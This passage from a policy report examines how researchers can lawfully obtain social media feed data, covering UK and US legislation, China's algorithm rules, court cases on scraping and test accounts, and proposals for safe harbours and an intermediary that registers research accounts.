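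A British scheme could be broader than the EU's. Section 154A counts research as independent if it is not carried out on behalf of a regulated platform, so the regulations could cover journalists and charities as well as universities. They could also apply to platforms far below the EU's threshold of 45 million monthly users. *Researcher access under the Online Safety Act*, an article on Project DISCO, a technology trade association's blog, calls the scope of "online safety matters" "potentially very broad". Section 154A allows different rules for different services, so the government could address this concern by starting with the largest platforms.

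The government does not appear to have made any regulations yet. It must first consult Ofcom, the Information Commissioner and representatives of platforms and researchers. Both Houses of Parliament must also approve the first set of regulations. On 30 March 2026, Baroness Lloyd told Parliament that the government had not yet published a consultation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026).

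In September, an expert taskforce recommended clearer guidance on scraping, a more standardised form of data donation and an intermediary established by law, according to *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026). The intermediary could help to accredit researchers and manage secure access. Boutopoulou (2026), the taskforce report's lead author, notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that the government still has to decide how such a body would be governed, funded and designed. Guidance on scraping could come much sooner than the intermediary.

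### The United States

No general federal law in the United States requires platforms to give researchers data. Much of what the American public knows about TikTok's internal research therefore comes from lawsuits.

The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA) would create a right of access. Under the bill, the National Science Foundation would review research proposals and the FTC would set privacy and security safeguards. Platforms would also have to publish moderation statistics, a library of advertisements and descriptions of their recommenders, according to Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026).

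An earlier version, the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2023), shows how the process might work. It limited researchers to data that was necessary for their project, feasible to provide and not otherwise available. It excluded private messages, biometric data and precise locations. A platform could appeal against an approved project, for instance if sharing the data would endanger users' privacy, but courts could not review whether a project qualified.

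The 2023 bill also required the FTC to review analyses for personal information and trade secrets before publication. Checking for personal information is reasonable, but the trade-secret review could cause problems. If researchers found that TikTok gave viewing time five times as much weight as likes, TikTok could call that ratio a trade secret, even though it might be the study's most important result. PolicySoup's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, a summary of the current bill, suggests that the bill also includes a review before publication.

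The current bill, the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025), was introduced on 1 December 2025 and referred to the Commerce Committee that day. BillTrack50, a legislative tracker, lists no later action. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Children's safety bills have advanced further. In August 2026, the same committee approved several, including the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to use "reasonable care" to avoid harming minors, according to MediaPost's *Senate Panel Advances Kids Safety Bills* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the House had already passed a different package, which several senators called "toothless". A duty of care would give researchers a reason to test feeds but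 would not by itself give them any data.

Some US states have passed laws restricting personalised feeds for minors. New York's SAFE for Kids Act of 2024 restricts these feeds for under-18s unless a parent consents. California's SB 976, from the same year, has similar restrictions and also requires platforms to publish how many minors use their services and how many of them have parental consent for a personalised feed. A federal judge blocked this disclosure requirement on 31 December 2024 while a legal challenge continued. Even if it took effect, it would not require platforms to disclose which videos appear in those feeds.

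### China

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. Platforms such as Douyin must tell users that they use a recommender and explain its basic principles. They must also offer either recommendations that do not rely on users' personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. Users must be able to choose or delete the tags that describe their interests.

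Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people have to register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launch. They also have to submit a security assessment of the algorithm. The maximum fine of 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) is tiny for a company of Douyin's size, but the authorities can also order a service to suspend updates, which would be far more serious for a video feed.

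The first public list, from August 2022, contained 30 algorithms, including Douyin's. Entries name the company, the product and the type of algorithm, and link to a short description of its purpose and how it works. The self-assessments are not public. Readers can confirm that Douyin predicts what users will engage with, but they cannot learn how much weight it gives a like or how often teenagers receive videos about dieting.

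The rules give outside researchers no right to request the self-assessments or data about feeds. Researchers can still use test accounts, as *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* did on Douyin. They could also check whether switching off personalisation works, using the same test as for the EU's feed without profiling.

### Test accounts, scraping and the law

Without official access, researchers often have to break a platform's rules. Terms of service typically require accurate registration details and forbid automated data collection without permission. An adult researcher who registers as a 16-year-old breaks the first rule, and using software to scroll through the feed and record the videos probably breaks the second. The platform can ban the account and may be able to sue for breach of contract.

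Breaking a platform's terms may also be a crime, depending on how a country defines unauthorised access to a computer. In the United States, researchers who wanted to test job websites for discrimination using fictitious accounts challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge held that breaking a website's terms in this way was not a crime under that law. The Supreme Court also interpreted the law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), although that case concerned a police officer who misused a database.

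Researchers who avoid criminal liability can still be sued for breach of contract. The analytics company hiQ persuaded an appeals court that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably did not violate the computer-misuse law. But in 2022, a judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's terms by scraping and by using fake profiles, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against the company. An academic purpose does not release researchers from a contract, though a university study might seem more sympathetic than a business that sells data.

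The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also criminalises unauthorised access, but researchers are less certain about when breaking a platform's terms makes access unauthorised, which is one reason guidance would help. Logging in with a false identity is riskier than collecting pages that anyone can open, because the account holder has accepted the terms.

Data protection law also applies, because a recording of a feed contains the faces, voices and usernames of people who never agreed to take part in a study. As in the EU, researchers in the UK need a legal basis for using this data, even if the videos are public. They can reduce the risk by storing only video identifiers and topic labels, but then other teams cannot apply a new classifier to videos that have since disappeared. Keeping the videos in a secure archive for approved researchers would be a better compromise for studies that others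 may want to repeat.

#### Facebook and X against researchers

A New York University team that included Laura Edelson ran a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements volunteers saw on Facebook. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to its advertising library and CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts. The company said it was protecting privacy in line with a settlement with the FTC. An FTC official replied that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

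The dispute never led to a court ruling on whether the research was lawful. Facebook could stop much of the team's work by closing accounts. In 2024 its parent company, Meta, shut down CrowdTangle, which left researchers with fewer ways to check Meta's platforms, whatever their legal position.

In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had scraped posts for reports on hate speech. X claimed that the reports had cost it millions of dollars in advertising. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. X appealed the decision.

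The dismissal is encouraging for researchers who publish critical findings, but it does not establish a general right to scrape. X had tried to recover advertising revenue lost because of what the group published, so a lawsuit over the cost of detecting and blocking automated accounts would raise a different question. Defending against even a weak lawsuit can be expensive, which may discourage small teams from starting an audit.

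### What a safe harbour would protect

A safe harbour protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. Boutopoulou suggests introducing one for scraping in the UK in the medium term. PATA includes one for the United States, and Senator Coons drafted a separate version in 2025 as an amendment to a bill on child sexual exploitation. The amendment's text, published by the U.S. Senate, fits feed audits unusually well.

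The amendment would stop platforms from suing people who collect public information through research accounts or automated tools, even if this breaks the terms of service. It covers information "recommended, targeted, or otherwise amplified" to a research account, so it would protect people who record which videos appear in a test account's feed and in what order. It is unclear whether the EU's rule on public data covers this information. The amendment also expressly allows accounts designed to observe what platforms show minors.

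Researchers would have to aim to inform the public, use the data for no other purpose and take reasonable steps to protect privacy. They could use a research account only for the project and only as long as necessary. Collecting data under these conditions would not by itself count as unauthorised access.

The amendment is not law, and it would restrict lawsuits but not account bans. TikTok could still remove test accounts as quickly as it did in Italy, where Mosnar and colleagues had to abandon their audit. To prevent this, the law would also have to limit when platforms may close research accounts.

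### Banning or exempting research accounts

Platforms have good reasons to ban automated accounts. Spammers and political operatives use them to inflate likes and followers, and they could easily pose as researchers if a platform exempted anyone who claimed to be one. Test accounts can also affect other people, since their likes may promote harmful videos and advertisers may pay to reach users who do not exist.

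These reasons are weaker for accounts that only watch videos and belong to an approved study. Such accounts are also few. Even an audit with 12,000 of them would add fewer than one account for every 10,000 monthly TikTok users in the EU. Platforms could exclude them from advertising bills and engagement figures once the study was over.

Researchers could register their accounts with the platform so that it does not ban them. But the platform could then show those accounts a safer feed than real users receive.

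An independent intermediary could keep the register instead, without showing it to TikTok. If TikTok banned a registered account, the intermediary could confirm that the account belonged to a study and ask TikTok to restore it. TikTok would then know it was a research account, so researchers should analyse the data from before and after the ban separately. They could also tell TikTok about a random half of their accounts from the start, then check whether those accounts received different videos from the rest.

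The British intermediary that the taskforce proposed could take on this role if the regulations allowed it. The role may become more important in Britain because the country has announced a social media ban for under-16s. Researchers may need test accounts that platforms would otherwise have to refuse, both to check whether platforms enforce the ban and to find out what a 14-year-old who gets around it would see.
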